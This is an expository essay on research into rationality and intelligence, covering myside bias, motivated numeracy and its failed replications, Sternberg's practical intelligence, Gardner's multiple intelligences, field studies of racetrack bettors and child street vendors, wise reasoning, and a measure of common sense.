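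Stanovich attributes the differences in rationality that test scores don't explain to thinking dispositions, but questionnaires about these dispositions have added surprisingly little. In one of Stanovich and West's studies, described by Burgoyne and colleagues, a composite of such questionnaires explained 3 per cent of the variance in rationality beyond what SAT scores explained. People may be poor judges of how carefully they think, in which case the questionnaires would miss much of the effect of dispositions.

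### One kind of rationality or several?

All these correlations are calculated as if rationality were one trait, which it may not be. Berthet and de Gardelle describe a split in the literature. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found a common competence, similar to *g*, behind several decision-making tasks, but researchers who used more varied tasks have mostly needed several factors to explain the results. Thurstone similarly objected to Spearman that the common factor depends on which tests are in the battery.

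Burgoyne and colleagues' factor accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in Linda-type problems, 33 per cent in the base-rate task and 11 per cent in card selection, so it is mostly skill with probability. Scores on the tasks might correlate because some people have taken a statistics course. In 2022 Nikola Erceg and colleagues likewise found only a weak rationality factor, and numeracy and open-minded thinking explained most of it.

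Large sets of reasoning tasks can correlate strongly even when single tasks correlate only weakly. The CART's probability and scientific reasoning questions correlated 0.79 with everything else in the test, according to Scattered Thoughts. Two sets of ten tasks would correlate almost as strongly, at 0.77, if the average correlation between any two tasks were only 0.25. In that case, knowing that someone avoids one error wouldn't help much to predict whether they will avoid another, although their overall rate of errors would be fairly predictable.

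Simon Jackson and colleagues (2016) measured fluid intelligence, how confident people felt as they weighed the evidence, and how confident they needed to be before they acted. People with high intelligence, low confidence and a high threshold for action did best on the reasoning tasks. Together the three measures fully accounted for the correlations between the tasks, so no separate rationality ability was needed to explain them. This supports Stanovich's view that good reasoning requires both ability and a habit of caution.

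Stanovich and West call rationality "multifarious" and expect it to include many different habits and pieces of knowledge, so their account does not require a single factor. This position is coherent, but it weakens the case for a single rationality quotient and means that dysrationalia is not one condition. For example, a surgeon might understand probability well and still keep investing in a failing restaurant because of the money already spent on it.

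### Do laboratory errors measure everyday judgement?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer rejects much of this research, arguing that many supposed errors are sensible responses to artificial questions. In ordinary conversation, "probable" can mean plausible or well supported by what one has just heard, and listeners assume that a speaker who describes Linda's politics wants them to use that information. Gigerenzer also argues that people evolved to learn from counts of events rather than percentages. Stated in counts, the virus problem says that out of 1,000 people, 1 has the virus and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive. The answer, about 1 in 51, is then much easier to see, and many more people get such problems right.

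Some of the answer keys are doubtful. One base-rate question in Burgoyne and colleagues' study described Kurt, a single man who works on Wall Street and wears Armani suits. He was supposedly drawn from a group with about 332 people living in farmhouses for every one living in a condominium. The official answer was that Kurt lives in a farmhouse. But if the description fits condominium residents 300 times as often, the odds that he lives in a condominium are 300 to 332, close to even. A participant who did this calculation well might have been marked wrong. Burgoyne and colleagues concede that reasonable people could disagree about the answer.

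Performance also changes with the wording. When Stanovich and West asked people to imagine being a police officer checking for under-age drinkers, accuracy rose by 50 per cent on a card-selection problem with the same logic as the one with letters and numbers. This makes it unlikely that people simply lack the relevant logic, and it suggests that a score on the abstract version poorly predicts how someone would check a familiar rule.

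Other errors may result from a reasonable short cut. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science outlines a theory in which the mind approximates probabilities by drawing samples instead of calculating. A person deciding whether to allow extra time for a train might recall four recent journeys. If 10 per cent of trains are seriously late, 66 per cent of such samples (0.9⁴) will include no serious delays, and the person will conclude that they never happen. The estimate is wrong, but recalling forty journeys to improve it would rarely be worth the effort.

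Stanovich's best-known reply is that more intelligent people tend to give the textbook answers. If those answers were misguided, the people best able to understand the problems should reject them. This argument has some force for the Linda and card selection problems. But anyone who uses intelligence to validate the textbook answers cannot also treat the correlation between intelligence and correct answers as an independent discovery. The same reasoning would also imply that the textbook answers are wrong for the base-rate problems on which intelligent people did worse, although the mathematics of the skin cancer problem is not in dispute.

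A more practical reply is that problems in life do not always come in a helpful form. Shops word their warranty offers to sell as many as possible, and a patient may well receive a test result as a percentage. People who can reason well only when the format is helpful will lose money and make worse medical choices. Stanovich and West list harms that they trace to such errors, including unnecessary surgery and money wasted on quack remedies. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues also found that lower decision-making scores predicted worse outcomes in people's lives after allowing for fluid intelligence, which would be odd if the tasks tested only how people handle wording.

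Gigerenzer's objection therefore limits what we can infer from a low score more than it undermines the whole programme. Someone who fails the virus problem may handle the same risk well when a doctor explains it with counts. A high score is better evidence, because it shows that the person can solve the problem even when it is badly presented. Still, these problems leave out much of everyday judgement. People can solve the Linda problem, for example, without finding out the facts about her, deciding whether the person describing her is honest, or giving up a cherished opinion. The need to give up opinions may be the most important omission, because Stanovich and West report that myside bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, is virtually independent of intelligence among university students.

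## Does intelligence reduce bias towards one's own side?

People usually hope for a particular answer when they weigh evidence about money, health or other people, so myside bias matters a good deal for everyday judgement. A buyer who loves a house reads a surveyor's warning about damp differently from one who wants an excuse to back out. Stanovich and his colleagues argue that intelligence gives almost no protection against this bias, and the evidence for this is fairly good. The stronger claim, that intelligence makes the bias worse because clever people are better at defending what they want to believe, has not held up well.

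### Measuring the bias

One way to measure this bias is to count how many more arguments people give for their own side than for the other. Maggie Toplak and Stanovich told participants that a year of university cost $12,000, of which students paid about $3,500 and taxpayers the rest. Participants then wrote arguments for and against making students pay the full cost.

Another method is to vary which side the evidence favours while keeping its quality the same. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) describes experiments in which Paul Klaczynski asked people to criticise flawed studies that either supported or contradicted their opinions. People with higher verbal ability wrote better criticisms of both kinds, but they were harsher on the studies that contradicted their opinions by the same margin as everyone else. For example, someone who finds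 eight flaws in an unwelcome study and six in a welcome one is a better critic than someone who finds four and two, but is equally biased.

A third design is between-subjects, like the framing experiments. Stanovich and West told one group of students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. In this group, 78 per cent thought the United States should ban it. Another group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the American car it actually described, and only 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it. The gap was as large among students with high test scores as among those with low ones.

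### Ability and the size of the bias

In 2007 Stanovich and West ran two experiments with 1,484 university students, looking for this bias in their opinions about groups they belonged to. Smokers were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and heavier drinkers played down the risks of alcohol. Across eight such comparisons there was very little evidence that more able students were less biased. In 2008 the same researchers had more than 1,200 people grade arguments about issues such as abortion. Experts had judged the arguments to be about equally good, but people gave higher grades to those for their own side. This bias was greater in people with stronger opinions but no smaller in people with higher ability.

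A single comparison in these studies could easily miss a modest benefit of intelligence. With 1,484 people divided equally by ability and by side, the margin of error when comparing the gap between sides in the two ability groups is about 0.2 standard deviations. The samples were also mostly students, which restricts the range of ability. But several kinds of task produced the same result, and some of the correlations were zero, so a large benefit is unlikely.

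As with framing, intelligence does help people avoid this bias when something alerts them to it, such as an instruction to set their beliefs aside. In one task, people must treat the premises as true even if they seem false, and judge whether "cigarettes are healthy" follows from "everything people smoke is healthy" and "people smoke cigarettes". It does follow, and more intelligent people do better on such problems. Participants in the abortion and car studies got no such warning.

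### Seeing bias in other people

The bias blind spot is the tendency to think oneself less biased than others. In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich gave students short descriptions of several biases and asked how prone they and the average student were to each. Students who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability and reflection had slightly larger blind spots. The New Yorker reported the study under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *the new yorker article on cognitive biases* pointed out that the paper twice says most biases are less common among people with higher cognitive ability.

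The 2012 study relied on students' own reports of their university entrance scores. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) instead gave Canadian and American adults an ability test. Scores correlated with the blind spot at 0.20 in both experiments, which had 653 and 404 participants. People in the first experiment rated the average respondent's confirmation bias at 4.8 on a seven-point scale and their own at 4.2.

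People with higher cognitive ability may be partly right to think they are less biased. In the second experiment they showed less bias on three of six tasks, although not on the one that measured self-serving judgement. But for five of the six biases, people who thought they were unusually resistant were no more resistant than anyone else.

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the blind spot arises largely from how the questions are asked. Participants read that people in general show a bias and then rate the average person, so they may be repeating what they were told. The researchers cite as evidence that people's ratings of themselves vary more than their ratings of others. This is weak support, because participants differ from one another but all rate the same average person.

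### The skin cream and the gun ban

The best-known evidence that ability makes partisan reasoning worse comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They showed 1,111 American adults the results of an imaginary experiment and asked what the results implied. In one version, the experiment tested a cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
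|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants saw only the four counts, without percentages. The cream seems to work if one compares the 223 users who got better with the 75 who got worse, or with the 107 non-users who got better. But about three users got better for every one who got worse, compared with about five to one among non-users, so the cream made recovery less likely. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both short cuts would give the wrong answer. In a second version, they swapped the column headings so that the cream worked.

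Two other versions replaced rashes with crime, using the same numbers for cities where crime had fallen or risen, with or without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers.

Across all four versions, 59 per cent of people answered wrongly. For the skin cream, numeracy helped and politics made no difference. Among the most numerate tenth, 75 per cent were right about the skin cream but only 57 per cent about the gun ban. On the gun ban, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics. Among people who scored three on the numeracy test, those whose side the data supported were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than those whose side the data contradicted. Among people who scored seven, the gap was 45 points.

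Kahan and colleagues explain this by the personal consequences of holding a belief. One voter's opinion about guns has almost no effect on crime, so being wrong does that voter no harm, but disagreeing with friends and colleagues about guns can do a great deal. People therefore have a reason to protect their group's view, and numerate people are better equipped to do so. If a quick look at the table gives an unwelcome answer, they do the harder calculation and discover that the quick answer was wrong, but if the quick answer is welcome, they stop there, like everyone else.

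On this account, the effect should be limited to questions where people's answers signal loyalty to their group. Kahan and colleagues stress that there are few such questions, and expect able people to use evidence better on other matters. A surgeon who misjudges a restaurant investment loses money, so the theory gives little reason to expect the surgeon's intelligence to make that decision worse.

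### Attempts to repeat the result

Even in the original data, the estimate of the 20-point increase, from 25 to 45, was imprecise. Its margin of error was 16 points, so the true increase could have been anywhere from 4 to 36. Only about a tenth of participants scored seven or more on the numeracy test. If they were evenly divided among the four versions and the two political sides, there were about 14 in each combination of version and side.

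Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the experiment on a large scale and fixed their analysis in advance. People again tended to give answers that suited their politics, but the tendency did not grow with numeracy in the way the theory predicts. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) state their result in the title of their paper, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*. A probability sample selects people at random from the population, so it represents the public better than an ordinary online panel.

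These larger studies should count for more than the original, so the claim that numeracy widens the partisan gap is probably wrong, or true only in special cases. The evidence still supports the weaker claim that numerate people are about as partisan as others in how they read political data, but they can still read it more accurately. For example, if 30 per cent of less numerate people are right when the answer is unwelcome and 45 per cent when it is welcome, and the figures for numerate people are 55 and 70 per cent, the gap is 15 points in both groups, but the numerate people are right far more often.

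### When favouring one's own view is reasonable

All of these measures treat it as an error to judge evidence by whether it agrees with one's opinion. But a surprising result is more likely to be a mistake than an expected one. Suppose a doctor is 90 per cent sure that a drug works. Half of all studies are sound and reach the right conclusion 90 per cent of the time, while the rest are no better than a coin toss. From the doctor's point of view, the chance that a sound study will find that the drug fails is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the chance that an unsound one will is 0.5. If a study does find this, the chance that it is sound is:

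0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.5) = 0.26

The same calculation gives 0.62 for a study finding that the drug works. The doctor is therefore right to rate the welcome study more highly, even if both used the same methods. But ignoring the unwelcome study would be a mistake, because it should lower the doctor's confidence in the drug from 90 to 79 per cent.

A similar objection applies to the gun-ban experiment. A numerate person who thinks gun bans reduce crime may recheck a table that seems to show the opposite because the result is surprising, just as someone would check a receipt that showed £2,000 for a week's groceries. The experiment can't easily separate what people want to be true from what they expect to be true. Listing more arguments for one's own side may not be a sign of bias either, since people often hold an opinion because they know more arguments for it.

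One reply is that participants had to say what the table showed, not whether gun bans work, and prior beliefs do not change the arithmetic. Another is that the doctor's reasoning is only as good as the evidence behind the original 90 per cent. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) distinguishes beliefs that observation can check from convictions that mostly express values, such as the view that drug companies make excessive profits. Myside bias mainly concerns convictions, and a conviction that came from parents and friends is a poor basis for judging a study. Even so, Stanovich and Toplak now doubt that most myside thinking is irrational. If they are right, the near-zero correlations show only that intelligent people are as attached to their opinions as anyone else, not that they reason badly.

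Some political disagreements also involve no error of reasoning. In *How to Think Rationally about World Problems*, Stanovich (2018) gives the example of how much economic growth to give up for cleaner air. People weigh the two differently, and more intelligence would not make them agree. Stanovich argues that expecting it to bring everyone round to one's own answer is itself a myside bias.

### Actively open-minded thinking

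Since intelligence predicts this bias so weakly, researchers have looked for a thinking disposition that predicts it better. The obvious candidate is actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and to change one's mind. The psychologist Jonathan Baron introduced the idea. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire in which people rate their agreement with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" (agreeing with this one lowers the score).

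The questionnaire for actively open-minded thinking predicts most kinds of reasoning surprisingly well. Scores correlated with all 20 subtests of the CART, Stanovich's rationality test, and improved on predictions from cognitive ability alone for 17 of them. But studies have repeatedly found that scores don't predict myside bias, even though avoiding that bias is close to the definition of actively open-minded thinking. Kahan and Corbin found that liberals and conservatives with high scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores, although a later study did not find this.

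Part of the problem may be that the questionnaire asks about opinions in general. A person who agrees that people should revise their conclusions may be thinking of which supermarket is cheaper, not how they voted. Some versions also used the word "belief", which religious people tend to take to mean their faith. When researchers changed "belief" to "opinion" in one version, the correlation between its scores and religious belief shrank from −0.42 to −0.20.

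Stanovich and Toplak offer a more basic explanation: myside bias may not be much of a personal trait. People who are very biased on one issue are not especially biased on others, but some issues provoke strong bias in almost everyone. If intelligence greatly reduced bias on every issue, more intelligent people would be consistently less biased than others. So it is more useful to ask how much a brilliant colleague cares about a question than whether they are biased in general.

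Education may reduce this bias a little. The Wright Initiative's *Myside bias example* mentions evidence that students who have spent longer at university show less of it. But these students are also older, and students who drop out may differ from those who stay.

### Superstition and conspiracy theories

Many unfounded beliefs are not convictions of this kind, and open-mindedness predicts them better. The correlation between open-mindedness and superstitious thinking was −0.44 in a university sample and −0.59 in a more varied online sample. For belief in conspiracy theories, Stanovich and Toplak's own questionnaire gave correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 among students and −0.48 online, although one study with other measures found only −0.07. The correlations may be weaker among students because their scores cover a narrower range.

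There is less evidence on intelligence itself. In *“Dysrationalia” Among University Students*, Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2019) gave 159 Croatian students a difficult test of pattern reasoning and asked about their belief in astrology, lucky objects and prophetic dreams. Scores on the reasoning test correlated −0.04 with these beliefs, and scores on a set of rationality tasks correlated −0.18. Erceg and colleagues conclude that intelligence and rationality are fundamentally different.

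The data cannot support such a broad conclusion. Because the study tested only 159 people, the true correlation for intelligence could be anywhere from about −0.19 to 0.12, a range that includes the figure for the rationality tasks. Most of the students were also well above average in ability and not very superstitious, with an average belief score of 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. The study suggests that among bright students, the brightest are about as likely as the others to trust a horoscope, but it provides little evidence about whether such students trust horoscopes less than the general public does.

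## Is practical intelligence a separate ability?

The American psychologist Robert Sternberg argues that IQ tests miss practical intelligence, the ability people use on ordinary problems that nobody has set for them. On this view, a mathematician who invests a pension in an obvious fraud has a high IQ but little practical intelligence. The evidence that this is a separate ability is weak. People who are good at a practical task mostly know a great deal about that task, and how sensibly people think about a personal problem depends partly on whether it is their own or someone else's.

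### Sternberg's three abilities

In *The Theory of Successful Intelligence*, Sternberg defines intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in life within one's society and culture. He divides it into analytic intelligence for comparing and evaluating, creative intelligence for coming up with ideas, and practical intelligence for making ideas work in ordinary settings. In his view, IQ tests mainly measure analytic intelligence.

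A weak version of this theory could easily fit into Carroll's hierarchy, with practical intelligence as one more broad ability under *g*. Sternberg makes the stronger claim that practical intelligence is largely independent of *g* and matters at least as much as *g* outside school.

Sternberg and his colleagues measure practical intelligence by testing tacit knowledge, which people pick up from experience without being taught and often cannot easily put into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Practical Intelligence* (Hedlund, Antonakis and Sternberg, 2002), published by the US Army Research Institute, applies the idea to the lessons that leaders learn on the job.

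A well-known item by Richard Wagner and Sternberg describes a manager in the second year of running a department of about thirty people. The department is doing reasonably well, one of the manager's two assistants is little help, and the manager wants to be promoted quickly but does not stand out from nine others of the same rank. Respondents rate how useful various actions would be, such as getting rid of weak staff, appearing in panel discussions on local television, making sure superiors hear about successes, and matching work better to each employee's strengths.

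The score is the distance between these ratings and the average ratings of successful managers. Suppose the managers' averages for the four actions, on a scale from 1 to 7, were 3, 2, 5 and 6. Someone who answers 2, 2, 5 and 7 is off by 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 2, which is a good score. Someone who answers 1, 1, 7 and 7 gets 10, and so does someone who answers 4 to everything. The person who answered 1, 1, 7 and 7 separated the good ideas from the bad but chose ratings at the ends of the scale, while the person who answered 4 every time showed no knowledge. Scores therefore depend partly on how people use rating scales.

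In one of Wagner and Sternberg's studies, 45 managers on a leadership course took a tacit knowledge test and an IQ test, then worked through two simulated management exercises. Tacit knowledge correlated 0.61 with performance in the exercises, and IQ correlated 0.38. Tacit knowledge and IQ correlated only 0.14 with each other. With 45 people, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.16 to 0.42. People who have already become managers also cover a narrow range of ability, which tends to lower correlations.

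In a 1988 master's thesis on 631 Air Force recruits, A. S. Eddy found a similar near-zero relation between tacit knowledge of management and scores on the armed forces' aptitude tests. The sample was large enough to detect a relation, but few recruits have ever managed anyone. If most of them were guessing at the answers, their tacit knowledge scores would not correlate with any other measure.

Tests of this kind usually do correlate with intelligence. McDaniel and colleagues (2007) combined many studies of situational judgement tests, which have much the same format, and found an average correlation of 0.35 with cognitive ability when people had to choose the best response. The correlation fell to 0.19 when people had to say what they would actually do, and those answers were more closely related to personality. Intelligence seems to matter more for knowing the right thing to do than for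 being inclined to do it.

### Brody, Gottfredson and Sternberg's reply

Sternberg also built a conventional-looking test, the Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test, with separate analytic, creative and practical questions. When the psychologist Nathan Brody reanalysed Sternberg's data in 2003, he found that the three scores correlated highly with one another and with a standard IQ test. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* describes stronger evidence against three distinct abilities. Analytic scores predicted creative work as well as creative scores did, and they predicted practical outcomes better than practical scores did. If the abilities were distinct, each score should have best predicted its own kind of achievement. The test as a whole added little to what *g* already predicted.

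Sternberg attributed the correlations to common-method variance, meaning that people who are good at multiple-choice questions do well on all of them, whatever the subject. A later project on university admissions partly supports this. Sternberg and his collaborators (2006) found that multiple-choice questions clustered together whether they were meant to be analytic, creative or practical, while tasks such as writing stories or judging filmed predicaments formed separate clusters. But if the practical questions mostly measure skill at multiple-choice tests, their results cannot support a theory of practical intelligence either.

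*Confirmatory Factor Analysis of the Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test* (Sternberg, Castejón and colleagues, 2001) gave Sternberg's side some statistical support. It compared several models using data from 3,278 students in the United States, Finland and Spain, and a model with three correlated abilities fitted better than one with only a general factor. This is not evidence against a general factor at the top of a hierarchy, because such a factor can account for the correlations among the three abilities. For example, if the abilities correlate 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, loadings on *g* of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduce all three correlations exactly. The hierarchical model then fits as well as the model with three correlated abilities, and more data from the test cannot distinguish them.

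Chooi, Long and Thompson (2014) conclude in *The Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test (Level-H) is a Measure of g* that the test measures general intelligence, but their figures don't entirely rule out Sternberg's separate abilities. Three separate abilities explained 22 per cent of the variance in university grades, against 14 per cent for their preferred general-factor model. Part of that gain is not evidence for separate abilities, because three predictors will always explain at least as much as one. Koke and Vernon (2003), in *The Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test (STAT) as a measure of academic achievement*, also found one general factor, yet practical scores still helped to predict grades after they allowed for scores on the Wonderlic, a short IQ test. However, grades are an odd way to test for practical intelligence, and a short IQ test leaves some of *g* unmeasured, so any other test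 could improve the prediction by measuring more of it.

The American psychologist Linda Gottfredson criticised the wider programme in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003). She argued that the theory is plausible only to readers who ignore considerable contrary evidence, and that selective reporting made its empirical claims look better than they were. She also objected, in the test company Riot IQ's summary, that practical intelligence has to be both specific to each setting and general across settings, a contradiction that leaves no result able to refute it. This objection does not quite defeat the theory, because a person could have a general talent for picking up tacit knowledge even though each piece of knowledge is specific to one setting. But learning from experience is one of the things *g* is supposed to reflect, so Sternberg would need to show that this talent differs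 from *g*.

In his reply, *Our research program validating the triarchic theory of successful intelligence* (2003), Sternberg defends the theory by appealing to the research as a whole. In *Academic and practical intelligence*, Grigorenko and colleagues from his group accept that conventional IQ tests predict performance in many situations and would not replace them with practical tests. They argue that someone who applies a mental process well in one setting may not apply it well in another.

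The group's most striking evidence for this comes from places where school and daily life teach different things. Among 85 children in a Kenyan village, those who knew more about herbal remedies for parasites tended to do worse on tests of vocabulary and school achievement. In the study by Grigorenko and colleagues, Yup'ik teenagers in remote Alaskan villages did worse than those in a larger town on conventional tests but better on questions about hunting, fishing and weather. The negative correlation in Kenya is surprising after a century of positive ones, but Sternberg himself has suggested an ordinary explanation: families who expect a child to stay in the village emphasise traditional knowledge, and families who expect the child to leave emphasise school. The children had learned different things, so their scores are weak evidence of how well each of them could learn.

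### Gardner's multiple intelligences

Howard Gardner, an American psychologist, went further than Sternberg in *Frames of Mind* (1983), proposing seven separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic (control of one's movements), interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, naturalistic, for recognising and classifying living things. Gardner relied less on test scores than on evidence such as brain injuries that destroy one skill and spare the rest, and prodigies who excel at only one thing.

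Visser, Ashton and Vernon (2006), in *Beyond g*, gave 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. The linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests all loaded substantially on a common factor. The exceptions were mostly tests that depended on movement, the senses or personality. Gardner objects that written tests measure linguistic or logical ability, whichever intelligence they are meant to test. That is a reasonable objection to written tests of how well someone handles people, but after four decades nobody has produced the alternative tests that would show the intelligences to be independent. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* objects more bluntly that calling athletic skill an intelligence only changes the meaning of the word.

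### Handicapping horses

Field studies avoid artificial questions by watching people do something they already care about. Ceci and Liker (1986), in *A Day at the Races*, studied 30 men who had gone to the racetrack regularly for years. They gave each man the facts about the horses in ten real races and asked him to predict which would have the shortest odds when betting closed. Fourteen did well enough to count as experts. They and the other sixteen had similar experience, and both groups had average IQs of about 100.

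Ceci and Liker then asked the men to work out the odds in 50 invented contests, each between a standard horse and a different rival. From these answers they estimated how each man combined information such as a horse's speed, its past earnings and the quality of its opponents. The experts let one fact change the meaning of another, rather than just adding up points for each. For example, they gave a slow time less weight if the horse had been forced to run wide. The complexity of a man's reasoning was almost uncorrelated with his IQ, and some experts with IQs in the 80s reasoned in more complex ways than non-experts with IQs well above average.

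The psychologists Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry (1988) replied that the study could hardly have found a relation with IQ even if one existed, because it used few people and unreliable measures of skill. Calculations support their point about sample size. Among 14 experts, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.5. Even with all 30 men, the range is −0.36 to 0.36, which includes the correlations researchers typically find between intelligence and a single reasoning task.

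The men's long practice also makes the result harder to interpret. Others who found handicapping hard may have given up years earlier, and intelligence could have affected how fast the remaining men learned without affecting how skilled they became. Only a study of beginners could test this. The standard of expertise was also unusual, because it was based on closing odds, which reflect how other people bet. The experts were very good at predicting those odds, but that is a different skill from picking winners or making money.

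It still holds that people don't need a high IQ to reason in a complicated way about a familiar subject, and an IQ score would have been a poor guide to which of these men could give good advice about a horse. But the skill was narrow. Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn report in *A day at the stock market* that such knowledge did not carry over to an unfamiliar situation until someone pointed out the similarities.

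### Arithmetic at the market stall

In Recife, Brazil, Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann (1985) posed as customers to test five children aged nine to fifteen who sold fruit and snacks in the street. The children got 98 per cent of 63 sums right at the stall. In a later formal test with pencil and paper, which used the same numbers, the children solved 74 per cent of the sums presented as stories about buying and selling, and 37 per cent of those presented as bare figures.

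One child, asked at the stall for the price of four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each, started from the price of three, 105, and added 35 to get 140. Given 35 × 4 on paper, the same child multiplied 4 by 5 to get 20, carried the 2, added it to the 3 to make 5, multiplied that by 4, and wrote 200. The child had half remembered a school procedure and did not notice that the answer was too high for four coconuts.

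Five children are too few to support any general percentage, but each child serves as their own control, which makes the comparison better than the sample size suggests. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) have since made a similar comparison with 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all could do complicated sums while selling, but they struggled with simpler ones in the form schools use. Larger rewards did not remove the gap, and memorised prices did not explain it. Schoolchildren from the same areas showed the reverse pattern, and only 1 per cent of them solved a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right.

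These results are strong evidence that someone can score badly on a school test and still be able to reason with numbers, but much weaker evidence for a separate practical intelligence. The stall and the classroom both require arithmetic, and the children had learned different methods for it. If market children had a general practical ability that schoolchildren lacked, they should also do better at tasks unrelated to selling, and none of these researchers tested that.

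### Wise reasoning

A quarrel with a brother over a parent's house has no right answer, unlike arithmetic at a market stall. Igor Grossmann, a psychologist in Canada, studies how people think about such conflicts. In much of this research, raters score what people say about a dilemma for four habits: admitting the limits of one's knowledge, expecting that things may change, considering other people's points of view and looking for a compromise. Other researchers use questionnaires. *Longitudinal Association Between Mindfulness and Wisdom* describes a Chinese scale on which people rate how true 14 statements about resolving conflicts are of them. Scoring a person's actual reasoning takes longer but is less likely to mislead, since people who never consider another point of view are unlikely to realize that they don't.

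These habits match fairly well what people mean by wisdom. *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* reports how people in 16 samples judged various individuals, including themselves. Their judgements varied along two dimensions, reflection and awareness of other people's feelings, and they thought the wisest individuals were high in both. They considered themselves less reflective than most of the wise examples but more aware of other people's feelings.

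Wise reasoning has only a weak positive correlation with intelligence. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023) found the same for wisdom in general in a meta-analysis of thirty years of research that combined many measures of wisdom. The correlation could be weak because wisdom is a separate ability, but also because it is a disposition or because the measures were poor.

Experiments help to choose between these explanations. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Ethan Kross (2014) asked people in relationships to imagine that either their own partner or a close friend's partner had been unfaithful. People reasoned more wisely about the friend's problem. The title refers to the biblical King Solomon, who gave others excellent advice but ruled his own life badly. The three experiments included 693 people in all. Only the third compared age groups, and it found about as large a gap at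 ages 60 to 80 as at 20 to 40, so decades of experience did not seem to close it.

One explanation for the gap is that people with a problem of their own focus on their hurt and what they want to happen, and stop looking for what they might have missed. Another is that people know more about their own partner than about a friend's, so they are right to express less doubt. The experiments count against the second explanation. When Grossmann and Kross told people to think about their own problem as an outsider would, the gap disappeared, although the instruction gave them no new information.

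If one sentence of instruction can make an ability appear or disappear, it is better described as a capacity that people often fail to use. This resembles Stanovich's distinction between the algorithmic mind and the reflective mind, and it applies to intelligent people as much as to anyone else. In Grossmann's diary research, the same person's reasoning also varied a good deal from one day's troubles to the next. A surgeon could therefore advise colleagues sensibly and still be foolish about a business partner.

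However, the scores have a serious limitation, because raters reward the form of an answer without knowing whether the decision would turn out well. For example, someone who sees both sides of a fraudster's proposal and looks for a compromise would score highly, even though the compromise would lose them money.

### Measuring common sense

"Common sense" is hard to test because its usual definition is circular. It is what all sensible people know, and sensible people are those who have it. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, avoided this circularity by letting the public decide what counts. They collected 4,407 claims from sources such as books of aphorisms, news stories, political emails and databases built for AI research. They then recruited 2,046 Americans through an online labour marketplace and asked each of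 them, for 50 of the claims, whether they agreed and whether they thought most others would.

Liu (2024), in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, sets out the formulas. If a proportion p of people agree with a claim, its consensus is 2 × |p − ½|, which is 0 when opinion splits evenly and 1 when everyone gives the same answer. Its awareness is the proportion who correctly predict the majority view. The overall score, which Whiting and Watts call commonsensicality, is the square root of consensus times awareness:

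commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) calculates a commonsense score for the claim "Experience is imperative to run a country". Of the 22 people who rated it, 19 agreed, giving a consensus of 0.73, and 21 expected others to agree, giving an awareness of 0.95. The score is √(0.73 × 0.95), or 0.83. By contrast, 12 of 21 people agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up".

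Plain statements of fact scored about 9 points out of 100 higher than opinions. *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, from Watts's CSSLab, adds that people predict one another's views almost perfectly on technical subjects but overestimate how many others share religious beliefs. Very few beliefs are common to everyone. In a sample of 50 claims, Whiting and Watts estimated that the largest group of people who agreed with one another on a quarter of the claims was about 8 per cent of the population. For half of the claims, the group shrank to almost nobody. These estimates rely on a statistical model to fill in missing answers, and Liu notes that the model probably exaggerates agreement.

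A person's own score likewise combines how often they agree with the majority and how often they correctly predict the majority's view. Someone who agrees on 40 of 50 claims and predicts 45 correctly would score √(0.8 × 0.9), or 85 per cent.

Age, income and political leaning made little difference to these scores. Magubane (2024) reports in *Researchers examine the self-serving fiction of ‘objective’ political news*, from an interview with Whiting, that education also made little difference. *Common sense is not actually very common* reports that social perceptiveness and a tendency to reflect did matter. A columnist who took the public version of the test describes both measures in Gulf Today's *I took personality test — and realised something shocking* (2024). One part included the problem about the drill and the hammer, and another showed photographs of people's eyes and asked what the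 people were feeling.

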